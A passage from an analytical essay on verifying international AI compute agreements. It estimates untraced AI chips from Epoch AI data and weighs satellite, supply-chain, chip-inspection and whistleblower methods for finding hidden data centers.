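If the true total is 10% higher than Epoch's estimate, the difference is 2 million H100e, twice the amount that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for. How much of that difference would add to the unaccounted-for amount depends on how Epoch estimated the traced part of the total.

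| Case (millions of H100e) | Total | Traced | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 20.2 | 15.7 | 4.5 |
| Total 10% higher, same amount traced | 22.2 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| Total 10% higher, same share traced | 22.2 | 17.3 | 4.9 |
| Same total, traced share 5 points lower | 20.2 | 14.7 | 5.5 |

The second row would apply if inspectors had counted the traced chips, because their count would not change with the estimate of the total. Epoch mostly calculates owners' holdings as shares of sales, so the third row is closer to its method, and an error in the total changes the residual less. But an error in the shares also changes the residual, and in the last row an error of five percentage points is enough to add a million to it.

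Nvidia's shipment figures give some evidence of how large the errors are. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell, through October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data compares these figures with its own estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

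That is good agreement for estimates based on revenue and prices. But the 460,000 missing Blackwell chips, at about 2.5 H100e each, amount to 1.15 million H100e. The surplus of Hoppers offsets 300,000 of this, so if Huang's numbers are exact, Epoch's figure for the two generations is about 850,000 H100e too low. Huang probably rounded his numbers, though Epoch doubts that rounding explains the Blackwell gap.

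A bookkeeping error had a similar effect in the other direction. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from "Other", the category for chips without a known owner. This inflated both "Other" and the world total by around a million H100e until Epoch corrected the data on April 15. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the uncorrected data, their residual should be about 3.5 million instead of 4.5 million.

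Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only chips sold by the largest designers from 2022 onward, so the true number sold is higher. It also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but this probably matters little while the stock is growing so fast.

Some sold chips may also not be running yet. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but assumes that only about 16 million were in operation, because chips take around three months to install. An inspector who compared sales with working data centers would therefore find about 4 million H100e missing even if nobody had hidden any.

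### Totals after 2025

Epoch AI's latest world total appears to be the one for the end of 2025, which is now out of date. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it reached about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026. A 10% error would then be 4 million H100e, twice what Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped of them in the third quarter of 2026.

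The same page gives a second estimate of China's share, based on customs records. About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, whereas the ownership data gave Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025. Both figures can be right, because the first concerns where chips are and the second who owns them, and they cover different periods. But a difference of five percentage points on a total of 20 million H100e means that another million H100e could be counted as China's or not, depending on the method.

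### Finding the buildings

A more direct approach is to look for the data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities with 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch has since expanded its search. Its *AI data centers* page puts the share at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and its *Methodology* for the data center hub puts it at 46% on December 3, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

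Epoch usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases. It then confirms the details with permits and satellite images, looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A site's chance of inclusion therefore depends heavily on publicity.

The located sites also allow a rough estimate of the world's currently deployed compute. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* page lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The four most powerful sites with published compute figures average about 1,080 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, the 96 sites hold about 16 million H100e, and if this is 46% of the world's deployed compute, the total is about 35 million. This is consistent with the figure of 40 million sold, since chips take time to be put into operation after they are sold. It does not confirm Epoch's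 sales data, because Epoch used those data to calculate the 46%.

By the same arithmetic, about 19 million H100e are at sites Epoch has not listed. The total could be this large even if very little of it is hidden, because Epoch prioritizes the largest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. Epoch also warns that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

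The largest data center on Epoch's list by compute, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.1 million H100e. A hidden cluster of a million would be nearly as large and would need close to a gigawatt of power. Satellites are better than the residual for detecting a site of that size. The residual is more informative about small sites, since a million H100e could fill at most 100 sites of 10,000.

### A test on sites that were already known

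Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is meant to recognize data centers from satellite images alone. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s). It missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

Missing all four small sites suggests a real weakness, because a classifier that could recognize half of all small sites would miss all four only 6% of the time. The strength of the evidence for large sites depends on how many were in the sample. If there had been 20 and the classifier had found them all, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%.

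But these calculations treat the sample as typical of the sites a government would want to find. Clymer could test the classifier only on data centers whose locations were already known, and a site may be known because it is conspicuous. Epoch's test of its benchmark method had the same limitation. A perfect score on known sites is good evidence about similar sites. Deliberate concealment lowers the chance of detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

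False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose a country has a million buildings large enough to hold a small data center, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. Inspectors would have to visit 10,000 buildings, perhaps to find one data center.

Whether small sites matter depends on the compute limit an agreement sets. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a definite ceiling. One would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another above 10²⁵, and the other two above 10²⁷. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in about a month, and 10,000 would reach 10²⁵ in the same time. Even 100,000 H100s would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁷. Satellites might therefore be enough to enforce the highest limit, but enforcing the lowest would require finding sites of a size that Clymer's classifier missed.

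### When every search looks for the same thing

Combining several methods improves detection if the methods fail independently. If three independent methods each find a given site half the time, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so together they find it 87.5% of the time. If all three rely on the same signal, they succeed or fail together, and the combined chance of finding the site is still 50%.

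Real methods lie between these extremes, partly because large sites are easier to find by any method. Suppose half of the hidden sites are large and half are small, and each method independently finds 90% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones. Each method still finds half of all sites. Together, the three find 99.9% of the large sites but only 27% of the small ones, or 63.5% overall. Six such methods would find 73%, compared with 98% if they were fully independent across all sites.

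Satellite, aerial and electricity monitoring seem to fit this pattern. Satellites and aircraft both look for the cooling equipment that removes the heat from a building's electricity use. A site with 10,000 H100e needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building its size. A site with 1,000 can use equipment like that on a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 draws about as much power as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions. Detection through building permits and staff doesn't depend on heat, but smaller sites also leave fewer documents and employ fewer people.

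The methods can also fail together for political reasons. Anyone with a satellite can photograph a country from orbit, but aerial surveillance requires access to its airspace and electricity monitoring requires its utilities to cooperate. If the government refuses both, only satellite imagery remains of the three methods in the first example, and the chance of detection is 50% again.

Researchers could use the overlap between separate searches to estimate how many data centers every search missed, as they have with lists of war deaths. But satellite images and electricity records are both more likely to reveal large sites, so the estimate would probably be too low.

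### Inspecting chips instead of searching for buildings

Other proposals start with the chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests checking declared chips by sampling. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights in the chip's memory, and developers would keep enough information about each training run to show how it produced those weights. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the saved records and check that each record matched a permitted run.

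The rule for sampling nuclear stores also applies here. If a developer has declared 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, about 300 random checks give inspectors a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. If only half of those chips saved a record during the run, inspectors need about 600 checks for the same chance of finding a record.

Inspectors cannot sample undeclared chips, just as they cannot sample undeclared nuclear plants, so Shavit's plan also includes monitoring the supply chain to prevent anyone from amassing a large stock of untracked chips. That would not account for the tens of millions of H100e sold before monitoring began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went to a monitored site, governments would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement took effect. If the world's stock kept growing at its recent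 rate, the chips that existed on that day would make up only about 16% of the total two years later. But those chips would be as powerful as before, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the compute needed for dangerous capabilities to fall.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centers. They expect secret sites to be hard to detect, and improvements in distributed training could let many small sites work together as one large one. The chip supply chain is narrow. In the simplest version of their plan, inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. This keeps the count valid after the inspection, as seals and cameras do for nuclear material.

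In the more advanced version, a server at a known location estimates roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. Delays can only raise this limit, so it holds whatever the owner does, unless someone has extracted the secret key the chip uses to identify itself.

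Supply-chain records would also improve the estimate of the residual. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Their records could replace Epoch's estimates, which are based on revenue and prices, and the memory makers' figures would help check TSMC's. Even so, a 1% error in a total of 20 million H100e would be 200,000 H100e, enough for twenty sites of 10,000 each. As in nuclear inspections, the allowable error stays the same while the total grows.

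In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat finding hidden data centers as a separate task from checking declared ones. They propose six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and they give satellite images only a supporting role.

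For hidden sites, the technical layers depend on complete chip records, since a sensor measures only the equipment it is attached to. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence do not depend on those records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing and interviews relatively simple to set up, but they rate the effectiveness of all three methods as unclear. They say the effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

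If each employee at a hidden site had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a site with 500 employees would have a 99% chance of being exposed, one with 100 a 63% chance and one with 20 an 18% chance. Size matters here, as it does for satellite detection. But the employees' decisions are unlikely to be independent, because people who work together face the same pressures and may share the same loyalties. Someone unwilling to report a site may also be willing to lie about it in an interview, so whistleblowing and interviews could fail together.
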